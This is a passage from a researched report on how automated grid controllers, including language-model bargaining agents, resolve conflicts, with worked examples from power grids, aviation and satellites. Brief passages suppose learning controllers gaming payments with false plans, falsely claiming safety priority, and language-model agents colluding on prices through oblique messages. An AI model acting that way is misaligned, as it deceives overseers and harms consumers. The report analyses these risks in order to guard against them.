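| Always use the midpoint, on the decibel scale | 0.053 |
| Always follow the twin | 0.159 |
| Always grant the coverage request | 0.665 |

Two of the fixed rules did better than an arbiter that always relied on the digital twin. A grid company that cannot keep its twin accurate might therefore be better off with a fixed rule.

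The test conditions favored the fallback, however. For the first ten steps the twin matched the network perfectly, which gave the arbiter time to find and store the best level. The twin then became inaccurate while the live network stayed the same, so the stored level was still the best. In practice, a twin often becomes inaccurate because the network has changed, and then the stored level may be wrong as well. Almohammedi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a slowly changing network. They also chose the threshold of 1 because it gave the lowest loss in the same runs they used to judge the method.

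The arbiter can also miss errors because it measures the twin's accuracy only at the power level in use. A twin that is accurate at that level but wrong at others would pass the check. A grid operator could not safely look for such errors by trying a setting that might start a cascade.

### Controllers that change after approval

All of these tests assume the controller on the grid is the one the engineers tested. If the owner retrains it, that may no longer be true, even if the hardware, maker and agreed settings stay the same.

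Retraining a controller can discard much of the evidence from earlier tests. If a controller gets through *n* randomly chosen disturbances without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 successful simulations, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Retraining produces a different controller, so strictly the count starts again from zero. This limit also applies only to the kinds of disturbance in the simulations, so it would not have covered the Texas outage if nobody had included it.

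Hard output limits are the most dependable remedy, because they stay the same whatever the controller learns. A separate, simpler program can cap a battery's output and how fast it changes. If the output may change by only 1 MW per second, a swing that repeats every 4.5 seconds cannot exceed 2.25 MW from top to bottom, and a swing that repeats four times a second cannot exceed 0.125 MW. The same cap would make a 10 MW battery take ten seconds to reach full output in an emergency, so regulators would have to allow faster changes when frequency is falling. Caps on individual batteries also do little to limit their combined effect, since a thousand batteries each capped at 3 MW can still add 3,000 MW of demand at once.

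A regulator could also repeat the 50.2 Hz mistake when setting the limits at which AI controllers must hand over to a simple backup. If every controller has the same voltage or frequency limit, they will all switch at once. The regulator should stagger the limits or make the change gradual.

NERC's draft standard for data centres, CLO-001-1, is a possible precedent for retesting after defined changes. According to PJM (2026), it covers the commissioning of new sites and later "qualified changes". For a learning controller, such changes could include new training, a new objective or a new source of measurements. The owner of a controller that learns continuously would have to retest it constantly. A more practical rule would let the owner train a copy elsewhere while the version on the grid stays fixed.

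Deciding how large a change needs a full test is harder. In the earlier voltage example, the inverter with a slope of 0.5 multiplied each error by about 0.8, so the error died away. If retraining raised the slope by 30%, to 0.65, the factor would be about 1.04 and the error would grow. A change of that size might be harmless on a strong part of the grid and dangerous on a weak one. The grid company should set the threshold for retesting, since the maker does not know how much margin the location has.

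Logs can show which version of a controller was running and what it measured, though they cannot prevent a failure. Owners of learning controllers should also keep a copy of every version they have used. Investigators could then feed the recorded measurements into the version that was running and see whether it repeats the action.

Staged release means updating a few devices first and waiting before updating the rest. It matters more now that makers can change equipment remotely. German technicians spent years visiting solar installations to correct their inverters. A maker could now correct thousands of inverters overnight over the internet, or introduce the same mistake into all of them. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world at once, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed.

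A small first stage can catch a defect in the update itself, but it may miss a problem that appears only when many devices interact. In the same voltage example, one inverter was stable on its own but two neighbouring ones were not, so a trial on a single inverter would have succeeded. Each stage should therefore include some groups of neighbouring devices and last long enough to cover different weather and line outages. Old and new versions will run side by side during the rollout, perhaps for months, so planners need to test that mixture too.

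## Which controller should give way?

A rule that both sides know beforehand should decide which controller gives way. Limits and tests govern how each device behaves, but two devices that stay within their limits can still need opposite things from the same line. Grid companies, airlines and satellite operators use several kinds of rule to decide who yields. The best rule depends on what both sides can find out in the time available and whether either would gain by cheating.

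### The area that lost the power replaces it

On the large North American grids, system operators use the area control error to decide who corrects an imbalance. Suppose areas A and B share a grid and have no trade scheduled between them. For each 0.1 Hz that frequency falls, power plants in A automatically add 800 MW and those in B add 1,200 MW. One of A's plants then fails, and the grid loses 1,000 MW. Frequency falls by 0.05 Hz, so A's remaining plants add 400 MW and B's add 600 MW. B's extra 600 MW flows to A.

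Each area's software now calculates its error from the unscheduled flow and the drop in frequency:

A's error = −600 − 10 × (−800) × (−0.05) = −1,000 MW

B's error = 600 − 10 × (−1,200) × (−0.05) = 0 MW

A's software therefore orders another 1,000 MW from A's plants, and B's software does nothing. As the new power arrives, frequency recovers and B's plants return to their earlier output.

The formula needs both terms. Without the frequency term, B would withdraw its 600 MW as A added 600 MW, and frequency would stay 0.05 Hz too low. If the areas corrected only frequency, A would add 400 MW and B 600 MW. Frequency would recover, but B would keep supplying power that A had not arranged to buy.

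An area has little room to cheat, because NERC requires neighbouring areas to use one agreed meter at each point where their grids meet, and software must recalculate the error at least every six seconds. The frequency bias is the weak point because it is an estimate. If B set its bias at −1,000 MW per 0.1 Hz when its plants actually supply 1,200, its error would be +100 MW, and its software would withdraw 100 MW of help while A was still short. Early research found that setting the bias too large does less harm than setting it too small.

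If A fails to correct its error, its neighbours' plants cover the shortage for a while, so one slow area does not immediately cause a blackout. A is penalised later, under the rule that measures each balancing authority by its area control error. FERC approved that rule in *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Reliability Standard*.

This method identifies the area where an imbalance began, but not the company that caused it. In July 2026, for example, PJM had to correct an error of nearly 4,000 MW because data centres had disconnected from the grid. The method also works only because megawatts add up, so meters around an area's border can measure the total imbalance inside. Voltages can't be added up this way, so no border meter in Spain could have shown which controller should have acted.

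### Machine before human in the air

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance unit called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, usually once a second, and estimates how soon they will come dangerously close. It first warns the pilots of traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

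Two aircraft that both climb could still collide, so their collision-avoidance units coordinate. The first unit to pick a direction sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher identification number reverses its choice. The numbers don't indicate which aircraft could climb more easily, but each unit already has both, so they can break the tie without comparing anything else.

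On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One air traffic officer in Zurich was handling both, along with a third aircraft on another radio frequency, while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the officer's visual conflict alarm and the direct phone lines. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last two minutes:

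| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alarm alerts an officer in Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by phone |
| 21:34:42 | Both TCAS units warn of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the officer does not notice the message |
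| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died. The Tupolev's copilot had twice questioned the descent.

Each crew could find support in its own manual. The Boeing operator's manual prohibited pilots from manoeuvring against an advisory, while the Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU called the international and national rules "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

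After the accident, ICAO (2002), the UN's civil aviation agency, reminded governments that its 1997 training objectives already covered this conflict. Under them, a pilot with conflicting instructions should follow TCAS. Air traffic officers also had to leave an aircraft's path alone once its pilot reported an advisory. But the Zurich officer gave the order seven seconds before the advisory, and the rule for officers then failed because the officer missed the Boeing's spoken report.

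ICAO strengthened the rule within about a year. Its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes both an August 2002 letter that urged governments to act and the amended procedures that took effect in 2003. The review began after a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, in which a crew also manoeuvred against its advisory after a conflicting instruction from the ground. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, states that pilots must now follow an advisory immediately even if it contradicts air traffic control. Only stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line*.

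ICAO gives a collision-avoidance advisory priority over air traffic control for two reasons, neither of which depends on the machine having better judgement. Air traffic control may not know that the advisory exists. The advisory is also coordinated with one given to the other aircraft, so a pilot who does the opposite may put the two on a collision course even if the other pilot responds correctly.

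Pilots still don't always follow TCAS advisories. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, studied more than 800 flights and found that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, although none of these cases led to an accident (Fortune, 2015). In a survey of 3,800 pilots that EUROCONTROL ran with the airline association IATA, pilots did not follow 15% of advisories and did the opposite in 6%. The main reason was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. That may sometimes be a good reason, but a pilot can also mistake one aircraft for another, especially at night. Michalski and Drozdowski, of EUROCONTROL, found that some aircraft in Europe fly every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only warnings.

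Engineers therefore had to plan for pilots who ignore TCAS. The units at Überlingen ran version 7 of the software, which could reverse an advisory, but not reliably when two aircraft at nearly the same height were both climbing or both descending because one pilot was ignoring TCAS. Version 7.1 recognises this situation and can tell the other pilot to reverse. A priority rule for grid controllers needs a similar provision, because the controller with priority may have to yield if the other one doesn't.

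Grid companies could copy this tie-break, but they couldn't trust each other the way flight crews do. Both crews want to avoid a collision, so neither gains by faking an advisory, whereas two battery owners compete for money. Giving each company a fixed number would also make the same one lose every tie. If two batteries tied 20 times a day and each loss cost 50 euros, the owner with the higher number would lose 365,000 euros a year. Having the two companies take turns giving way would be fairer and just as fast.

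### Agreed right of way in orbit

Satellite operators usually have days to decide who moves, but they can still fail to agree. On 2 September 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) fired the thrusters of its Aeolus satellite to avoid one of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. No rule required either operator to move, and neither planned to when they emailed each other five days earlier, when the risk of collision was about 1 in 50,000. The estimate then rose above 1 in 1,000, ten times ESA's threshold for acting. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the later messages.

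If both operators move their satellites without telling each other, the manoeuvres can cancel out. Two satellites that would pass 100 metres apart will still do so if each climbs by 300 metres. Automatic avoidance makes this more likely, because each operator's staff may not know what the other's software is about to do.

Under a March 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, which stay on course so that SpaceX's software can rely on their predicted paths. The agreement gives the duty to move to the operator that can do so most easily, because Starlink satellites already avoid collisions automatically.

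Operators could not email each other about every case at today's volumes. SpaceX reported more than 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, roughly 800 a day. But satellites still have no general right-of-way rule, and an agreement helps only with the operators that sign it. In December 2025 a satellite newly launched from China passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX said nobody had coordinated the launch with it. SpaceX then announced it would lower about 4,400 satellites during 2026, partly to reach less crowded orbits.

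Where no agreement exists, the more cautious operator usually moves first and uses its own fuel. SpaceX moves its satellites when the collision risk is much lower than the customary threshold of 1 in 10,000, so an operator with a higher threshold can wait for SpaceX to move. Similarly, when the two transformers are set unequally, the one with the tighter setting makes all the adjustments.

Agreements between pairs of companies also become unmanageable as the number of companies grows. Fifty battery owners on one regional grid would need 1,225 separate agreements (50 × 49 ÷ 2). A grid company could avoid this by writing a single right-of-way rule into its connection requirements. The rule could require the battery that can change its output at the lowest cost to do so first, but owners would then have a reason to overstate their costs.

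### Grid limits before market plans

A different approach lets traders do as they like until the wires are in danger. BDEW, the German energy industry association, proposed a traffic-light scheme for local grids in 2015:

- **Green:** the grid has room, and customers and traders follow the market.
- **Amber:** the local grid company expects a bottleneck and calls on customers who have agreed, for payment, to change their use.
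- **Red:** the grid is in immediate danger, and the company's orders override any trade.

Germany has since written part of the red phase into law. Since January 2024, local grid companies have been able to reduce the power of newly connected heat pumps, car chargers and batteries when a line is about to overload. They must generally leave each device at least 4.2 kW, and the owners pay lower grid fees in return.

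The grid company needs good measurements to choose the right colour, and many German grid companies still lack them. The amber phase also rewards false plans. Suppose the owner of a 3 MW battery does not intend to charge it at six in the evening, when the grid company pays 50 euros per megawatt-hour to cancel demand. The owner can schedule an hour of charging, accept 150 euros to cancel it and leave the battery idle. The grid company cannot easily prove that the plan was false. Trading software that learns from past revenue could find this strategy without being programmed to.

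Australian grid companies use dynamic operating envelopes, which are limits on how much power a customer may take from the grid or send to it in each period. In South Australia, a home with solar panels can typically export up to 10 kW when the local grid has room, but only 1.5 kW when it doesn't. Within those limits, the owner's software can pursue any aim. The grid company needs to know about its own lines and voltages but not the owner's trading strategy, which can stay private.

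The company still has to decide how to divide the export capacity. If a transformer can accept 300 kW from 100 homes, equal shares would be 3 kW each. Exports from homes at the far end of the line raise the voltage more, so the grid could accept more solar power in total if homes near the transformer had larger shares, but this would penalise people for living farther away.

When a home loses its internet connection, its solar system falls back to the 1.5 kW limit. This protects the line if one home goes offline, but a failure at a communications company could disconnect many homes at once. If 100,000 homes fell from 10 kW to 1.5 kW together, the grid would lose 850 MW of solar power. As with Germany's 50.2 Hz rule, the fallback should be gradual or staggered.

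In the US, FERC's Order 2222 of 2020 opened wholesale markets to groups of small batteries, solar panels and flexible appliances. A regional system operator can tell such a group to change its output, but the local utility can override the instruction when necessary to keep its own network safe and reliable. FERC required the override process to be transparent and non-discriminatory, because a utility might otherwise cite safety for an override meant to protect its own business. The group can still face the usual penalties for failing to deliver, even when an override caused the failure.

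Order 2222 settles which controller should give way, a question that remains open in Britain. Putting the local company first makes sense on an ordinary day, since it knows its own lines best, but could be dangerous in a frequency emergency. If a system operator calls for 2,000 MW from small batteries and local companies block 30% of it, the grid is 600 MW short when it needs the power most. Local companies should therefore announce their limits before an emergency, so that the system operator counts only on power the local lines can carry.

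### Safety first, and who defines safety

A more general rule ranks the controllers' aims, usually with safety at the top, and requires the controller with the lower-ranked aim to yield. AURA's arbiter used such a ranking in a single phone cell. Belter and Głąbowski propose a fuller version for telecom networks, in which an arbiter ranks each request by how critical the service is, the operator's policy, and how soon the action would become useless. A controller's rank depends on its current task, not on how sophisticated its AI is.

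The arbiter's decision would also depend on whether an action is easy to undo and how much harm the conflict could do. The arbiter could then accept, modify, delay or reject a request, or reverse an action already taken. A controller that gives way may still achieve part of its aim. In one example, an energy-saving program requests permission to switch off a carrier, a band of radio frequencies, just before traffic is due to rise. The arbiter reduces the carrier's power instead, which saves some energy and keeps the capacity available.

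The arbiter must finish its checks after a controller makes its decision and before the equipment must act. If a control loop has 100 milliseconds, and making the decision takes 60 and carrying it out takes 20, the arbiter has 20 milliseconds. If it cannot find a compromise in that time, Belter and Głąbowski propose that it reject the lower-ranked request and let the other go ahead.

A company can easily cheat by labeling every request a safety matter. Suppose three companies each send 100 requests a day, and five of each company's requests really concern safety. If one company labels all 100 of its requests as safety, the arbiter receives 110 such labels, only 15 of them genuine. That company's ordinary requests now outrank its competitors' ordinary requests. Once the others copy it, all 300 requests carry the label, and the ranking no longer separates safety requests from ordinary ones.

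Ranking by urgency has a similar flaw, because a controller can make any request urgent by submitting it late.

Grid companies could make false claims harder by accepting a safety label only when a shared meter shows a problem, such as a voltage outside its limits. But a controller can create a real problem to qualify. A battery's software might sell almost all the battery's energy at a high price, then request priority for recharging because the emergency reserve is too low. The meter would correctly show a shortage, so the rule should also check the cause and deny priority if the battery's own trading created the shortage.

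Audits can deter false claims if the penalty is large enough. If false claims earn 50 euros each and auditors catch 2% of them, the penalty has to exceed 50 ÷ 0.02, or 2,500 euros, for cheating to lose money on average. Companies should bear the penalty even if nobody programmed the controller to cheat. A controller that learns from its results may start using the safety label falsely because it gets requests accepted, and its owner may not know.

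The table compares the five rules.

| Rule | Information needed | Speed | If one side ignores the rule | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The area with the imbalance corrects it | Border flows, trade schedules and frequency | Error updated within six seconds, correction in minutes | Neighbours cover the gap and regulators can penalise the area | Understate the frequency bias |
| Machine before human | Nearby aircraft's heights and the other unit's choice | Seconds | The other unit may reverse its advisory | Little to gain |
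| Agreed right of way | Predicted paths and planned manoeuvres | Usually hours to days | The other operator must move, if it finds out in time | Wait for a more cautious operator to move |
| Grid limits before market plans | Local flows and voltages | Minutes, or limits set a day ahead | The grid company can cut the customer off | Schedule a trade in order to be paid to cancel it |
| Safety first | The aim and likely effects of each request | Milliseconds to minutes, depending on the checks | The arbiter blocks the order, if it passes through the arbiter | Label ordinary requests as safety |

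### Equal claims and users who are always last

A ranking cannot settle every conflict. Belter and Głąbowski leave open what to do when two controllers are equally critical, or when their aims can't be measured on the same scale. For example, a grid company may need to cut demand to stop frequency from falling, while a phone company needs the same power to keep emergency calls working. Both are safety needs, and neither company's software can calculate how much one is worth relative to the other.

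Someone with public authority has to decide beforehand which controller should give way. If nobody has, the arbiter could choose the action that is easier to reverse. Phone masts could run on batteries for an hour, for instance, while a collapsed grid may take many hours to restart. This default is reasonable, but here it only works if the batteries are charged and the arbiter knows that they are.

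A strict ranking would also let a tiny improvement in safety outweigh any loss to another user. Regulators can avoid this by setting limits for each safety measurement and giving safety absolute priority only when a measurement is outside them. If voltage may range from 0.95 to 1.05 times its normal value, a controller would not get priority for moving it from 1.02 to 1.01.

The opposite problem is that low-priority users may never get a turn. Some British grid companies cut the output of the most recently connected generators first when a line is full. If four wind farms each produce 10 MW and the line can take only 30 MW, the newest farm has to stop completely, while sharing the cut equally would reduce each farm's output by 2.5 MW. The older owners can reply that they invested before the line was crowded. That is a good reason to protect their income, but compensation could do that even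 if they shared the cut.

Computer operating systems keep low-priority tasks from waiting indefinitely by raising a task's priority the longer it waits. A grid arbiter could give safety requests 100 points, contracted services 50 and ordinary requests 10, and add one point for each minute of waiting. An ordinary request would then match a new contracted service request after 40 minutes and a new safety request after 90, so the arbiter would have to cap the scores of non-safety requests below 100. Another remedy is a guaranteed minimum, such as the 4.2 kW that German grid companies must leave each device.

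Neither remedy works if the higher-ranked users need everything that is left. In Texas in February 2021, grid companies planned to rotate power cuts so that no neighbourhood would lose electricity for long. The shortage was so large that some companies had almost no circuits left to rotate after sparing those serving hospitals and other critical customers. Homes on a hospital's circuit kept their power, while homes on other circuits went without it for days. With more switches on each circuit, the companies could have kept the hospitals supplied and shared the cuts among more homes.

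## Can controllers bargain their way to agreement?

Controllers can agree on who should act by bargaining if they have minutes to spare and their owners have settled the terms beforehand. A fixed priority rule is faster, but it may make the wrong controller give way because it ignores what giving way costs that day. Two neighbouring US system operators, PJM and MISO, have bargained over congested lines since 2005, and researchers have since simulated software agents that bargain in a similar way.

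### How PJM and MISO share a congested line

Electricity spreads over every path between a power plant and its customers, so plants in MISO's region can use up the capacity of a line in PJM's. When that line reaches its limit, either operator can relieve it by turning some plants down and others up. This costs money because the plants turned up are usually more expensive to run.

Under an older North American procedure, a reliability coordinator ordered neighbours to cut trades or change their plants' output, whatever that cost. PJM and MISO replaced this with market-to-market coordination, which Potomac Economics' *OMS-RSC Seams Study* (2020) describes step by step:

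1. The operator responsible for the line calculates its shadow price, which is what the last megawatt of relief costs it.
2. It sends the neighbour this price and the amount of relief it would like.
3. The neighbour provides relief up to that amount, as long as each megawatt costs it no more than the price.
4. Both operators update their figures every five minutes.

Suppose a line in PJM's region needs 50 MW of relief. If PJM provides x megawatts, its last one costs 20 + x dollars an hour. If MISO provides y megawatts, its last one costs 10 + 0.5y. Acting alone, PJM would pay 70 dollars for the last megawatt and 2,250 dollars an hour in total. The cheapest split makes the last megawatt cost the same on both sides:

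20 + x = 10 + 0.5y, where x + y = 50

PJM then provides 10 MW and MISO 40 MW, at a price of 30 dollars. PJM spends 250 dollars an hour and MISO spends 800, for a total of 1,050.

The operators can find this split without showing each other their plants' costs. If PJM asked for only 20 MW, its own last megawatt would cost $50 and MISO's would cost $20. The operators could tell from this gap that a larger request would save money.

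A separate rule determines who pays. Each operator has a firm flow entitlement, a fixed amount of power that its plants and customers may send over the other's line. Suppose MISO's entitlement is 200 MW. If its flow after the relief is 180 MW, PJM pays it for the unused 20 MW, which comes to 600 dollars an hour at the price of 30 dollars per MWh. If its flow is still 230 MW, MISO pays PJM 900 dollars an hour. MISO provides the same 40 MW of relief in both cases, so a disagreement about money doesn't have to delay it. Other infrastructure companies could copy this separation without adopting the rest of the scheme.

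The terms can still cause disputes. Electricity suppliers brought a complaint against both operators over how to interpret the agreement. In comments on the complaint, Potomac Economics (2017), MISO's independent market monitor, warned that the interpretation could affect which plants ran and what electricity cost, as well as the payments between the operators.

### What the market monitor found

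The five-minute exchange can swing back and forth, like the controllers that react too strongly to each other. If PJM asked MISO for all 50 MW, MISO would provide them at a cost of 35 dollars for the last megawatt. The line would no longer be congested, so PJM's shadow price and its next request would fall to zero. MISO would then withdraw its relief, and five minutes later the line would be overloaded again.

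Potomac Economics measured how often this happened between MISO and SPP, the system operator to its west, which use the same process. It examined 46,058 five-minute intervals between June 2018 and May 2019.

| Problem | How Potomac Economics identified it | Share of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Request too small | The line operator's price stayed more than $100 above the neighbour's | 3.2% |
| Oscillation | The price went from above $100 to zero and back, or an overloaded line became uncongested within ten minutes | 3.6% |
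| Volatile request | The request changed within five minutes by more than 10 MW or 3% of the line's limit, whichever was greater | 21.8% |

At least one of these problems affected 26% of the intervals, mainly because the software calculated requests without comparing the two operators' costs. While the line was within its limit, the software added a preset share of the line's capacity, typically 5 or 10%, to the request. When the line became overloaded, it requested the excess flow instead, which averaged 3% of capacity, so the request could shrink as the need for relief grew.

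Oscillation was worst where the operator responsible for the line had almost no plants that could relieve it, while the neighbour had many that could do so quickly and cheaply, such as wind farms. The operators can damp the swings by holding the price at its recent average. Potomac Economics considers this an improvement but not a lasting solution, and recommends basing requests on what relief costs each side.

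Better requests would have reduced the value of congestion by $41.3 million over the year, or about 20%. This figure is approximate because the monitor had no bid data for SPP's plants and had to estimate their costs. Mismatched prices also cost MISO's customers about $6 million a year, because MISO sometimes owed SPP more for using a line than it had collected from its own market.

PJM and MISO have fixed some of these faults on their own border. MISO used to ask a cheaper neighbour for extra relief only when MISO could keep the line within its limit, but MISO and PJM (2020) report that it now asks in other cases too. But reform can be slow even between willing partners. According to Brattle's *The Need for Intertie Optimization*, market monitors have urged better use of the lines between US regions for nearly two decades, and power still sometimes flows from expensive regions to cheap ones.

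### Language-model agents bargain over batteries

PJM and MISO exchange numbers under a contract that took lawyers and engineers years to refine. Language models might let controllers bargain without a custom scheme for each pair. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) tested this at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*.

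The simulated local grid had 123 connection points, two diesel generators, three solar plants and two batteries. Two programs competed to control this equipment. One minimised the cost of electricity, and the other protected the grid's resilience by saving diesel and keeping the batteries charged. Each program had its own agent, based on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to represent it. The agent could query its program for the ideal setpoints and the least harmful way to concede, but did not have to reveal the program's objective to the other agent.

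The test covered one evening hour, when electricity from the main grid cost more than average. The cost agent's plan had the diesel generators producing 0.6 MW and the batteries discharging at 0.34 MW. The resilience agent's plan used no diesel and charged the batteries at 0.34 MW. The midpoint between the plans was 0.3 MW of diesel power with the batteries idle.

Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of three methods:

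- **Direct bargaining:** the two agents exchanged offers and counter-offers.
- **Mediator:** a third language-model agent collected their offers and proposed compromises.
- **Fixed formula:** a conventional program calculated each compromise as a weighted average of the two offers.

In one randomly chosen trial of each method, direct bargaining produced a deal in 5 rounds and the mediator in 9. With the formula, the agents had not agreed by the 10-round limit. The cost agent kept asking for the batteries to discharge, while the resilience agent kept asking for them to charge. The resilience agent also reduced its flexibility from 0.3 in the early rounds to 0.02 in the last, on a scale where 1 means moving all the way to the proposed compromise. One trial per method is too few to show which is fastest, and another run of the formula might well have ended in agreement.

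The next table gives the average scores over all 20 trials. A score of 1 is the best result an agent could get and 0 is the worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first offers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both programs could do better than the midpoint, which splits every difference, because they valued the equipment differently. In the direct bargaining trial, they settled on no diesel and 0.235 MW from the batteries. The resilience program counts a megawatt of diesel and a megawatt of battery power as equally bad, so it preferred 0.235 MW of battery power to the midpoint's 0.3 MW of diesel. The cost program saved more money with the batteries than with diesel, so it gave up the diesel first.

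Poudel and colleagues conclude that direct bargaining was the most efficient approach but gave variable and less fair results, while more structure made results steadier and fairer but less efficient. The average scores don't show this difference in fairness, since the gap between the two agents is widest with the mediator. Direct bargaining may have favoured different agents in different trials, so that the unfairness largely averaged out. Fairness on average would not help a company that lost on the day of an emergency. The inputs were identical in every trial, so the variation came from the language model itself, and a grid company could not tell beforehand which deal it would get.

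### Why a concession may earn nothing

The formula is supposed to reward agents that compromise. After the first round, it gives each agent a weight:

weight = distance from the agent's first offer to the last compromise ÷ distance from its current offer to the last compromise

An agent that has halved its distance therefore has a weight of 2. The next compromise is the weighted average of the current offers, so in principle a flexible agent pulls the compromise closer to its own position.

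Suppose two agents bargain over a single setpoint, and their first offers are 0 and 10. The first compromise is 5. The first agent then concedes generously and moves to 4, which leaves a distance of 1 and gives it a weight of 5. The second agent barely concedes and moves to 9, which leaves a distance of 4 and gives it a weight of 1.25. The next compromise is:

(5 × 4 + 1.25 × 9) ÷ (5 + 1.25) = 5

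The compromise has not moved, because the first agent's weight is four times as large but its offer is now only a quarter as far from the compromise. The same happens however far each agent moves, in this round and in later ones, as long as both move straight toward the compromise. An agent therefore gets the same compromise whether it concedes a lot or a little.

With several setpoints, an agent can shift the compromise by conceding more on some than on others. In one such reply that Poudel and colleagues print from a session with the mediator, the cost agent reduced its diesel request from 0.6 to 0.336 MW but kept almost all of its battery request. If the resilience agent had not changed its requests, the formula would have moved the compromise from 0.3 to about 0.2 MW of diesel, and from idle batteries to about 0.05 MW of discharge. The formula therefore helps most when the agents care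 about different setpoints and least when they care about the same one, which is when a conflict is hardest to resolve.

An agent can also gain from an extreme first offer. If the second agent wants 10 but opens with 20, the first compromise is 10. The experiment didn't test this, because the agents had instructions to open with the ideal setpoints their programs calculated.

### Agents that count their neighbours' losses

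Another approach is to design each agent to give weight to what happens to the others. Hines, Balasubramaniam and Cotilla Sanchez (2009), in *Cascading failures in power grids*, call ordinary relays "rather selfish" and propose reciprocal altruism, a term from biology for helping others who can be expected to help in return. Vampire bats do this when they share food with a bat that has failed to find any.

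On a grid, an agent would add its neighbours' losses to its own before deciding what to do. Suppose it can end an overload by cutting 10 MW of supply to its own customers at a cost of $5,000, and the overload would otherwise cost a neighbour $40,000. The agent would make the cut if it counted both losses, but not if it counted only its own.

*Reciprocally altruistic agents for the mitigation of cascading failures* (Hines and Talukdar, 2009) simulated a grid with 300 connection points and an agent at each. The simulations covered 100 disturbances, each removing 4 to 15 lines at once. Every second, the agents measured currents and voltages, shared data with neighbours and chose whether to reduce demand, reduce generation or adjust generator voltages. An agent's close neighbours were those within a set number of lines of it, called the radius.

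In a second version, the agents also negotiated. Each told the neighbours that seemed to need to act what it thought everyone should do. If a neighbour had reached a different answer, it replied with measurements that the first agent lacked, and both recalculated. Hines (2007), in *A Decentralized Approach to Reducing the Social Costs of Cascading Failures*, gives the average cost of each set-up as a share of the cost of a complete blackout:

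| Set-up | Average cost |
|---|---|
| No agents | 32.6% |
| Radius of 1 line | 10.0% |
| Radius of 2 lines | 9.7% |
| Radius of 3 lines | 4.3% |
| Radius of 4 lines | 6.1% |
| Radius of 5 lines | 8.1% |
| Negotiating agents, radius of 1, 2 or 3 lines | 4.1% |
| One controller with complete information | 3.1% |

The negotiating agents reduced the average cost by 87% and did nearly as well as a single controller with complete information. But in one disturbance, with a radius of two lines, negotiation increased the data each agent sent from about 7 to 237 kilobytes a second. Without negotiation, results were worse when the radius was above three lines, although a few large blackouts among the 100 cases could explain that.

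Averages also hide some failures. In a few of the 100 cases, the agents caused a large blackout that would not have happened without them. The agents had goals only for overloaded lines and low voltage, so they would have needed different ones to help with high voltage like Spain's.

The larger difficulty is that Hines and Talukdar's agents had nothing to bargain about. People had given them all the same list of costs, so they could disagree only about the facts, and sharing measurements resolved that. Agents from competing companies would also disagree about whose losses matter more. A company could quietly program its agent to ignore the neighbours' losses while still benefiting from their help. Bats can stop feeding a bat that never shares, but large cascading failures are so rare that such an agent might go unnoticed for years.

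### False costs, collusion and people left out

Bargaining gives companies a reason to exaggerate their costs. Suppose companies A and B have the same costs as PJM and MISO in the earlier example, and A pays B the agreed price for every megawatt of relief. If B is honest, it provides 40 MW at 30 dollars each, receives 1,200 dollars an hour, spends 800 and makes a profit of 400. If B instead claims that its last megawatt costs 10 + y dollars when it provides y MW, the two companies' costs for the last megawatt appear to match at 40 dollars, with A providing 20 MW and B 30 MW. B still receives 1,200 dollars but spends only 525, so its profit rises to 675. A's total cost rises by 350 dollars, of which 275 is B's added profit and 75 is wasted on running more expensive plants.

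No procedure can remove this problem entirely. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side's costs are private and a deal might not be worthwhile, some worthwhile deals will fail unless an outsider subsidises the bargaining. PJM and MISO avoid the worst of this problem because neither owns the power plants or keeps a profit from the relief, and independent monitors check the plants' bids. Battery companies that bargained directly would have no such checks unless a regulator added them. Attackers could exploit the same weakness by altering the controllers' messages. Darius and colleagues warn that false data could break coordination between agents on a smart grid and disable protection that depends on it.

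Companies that bargain every day could also learn to collude. Suppose a grid company buys the 50 MW from A and B at a single price, and each adds 20 dollars to its stated cost. A still provides 10 MW and B 40 MW, but the price rises from 30 dollars to 50, and the grid company pays 2,500 dollars an hour instead of 1,500. The split is still the cheapest one, so an auditor checking only for efficiency would find nothing wrong. Two language models could reach such an arrangement through messages that never mention prices. Regulators would need to compare the stated costs with fuel use and battery wear, and to keep the messages as evidence.

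Even an honest deal can harm somebody who had no part in it. The split between PJM and MISO saves 1,200 dollars an hour compared with PJM acting alone. If the changed flows overloaded a third company's line and forced it to spend 1,500 dollars, the deal would cost more than it saved, yet both parties would still want it. Before accepting a deal, a grid company should simulate its effect on every line nearby, including lines owned by companies outside the deal. Customers are even easier to overlook, because no agent represents the homes that would lose power.

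### Too little, too late in Italy

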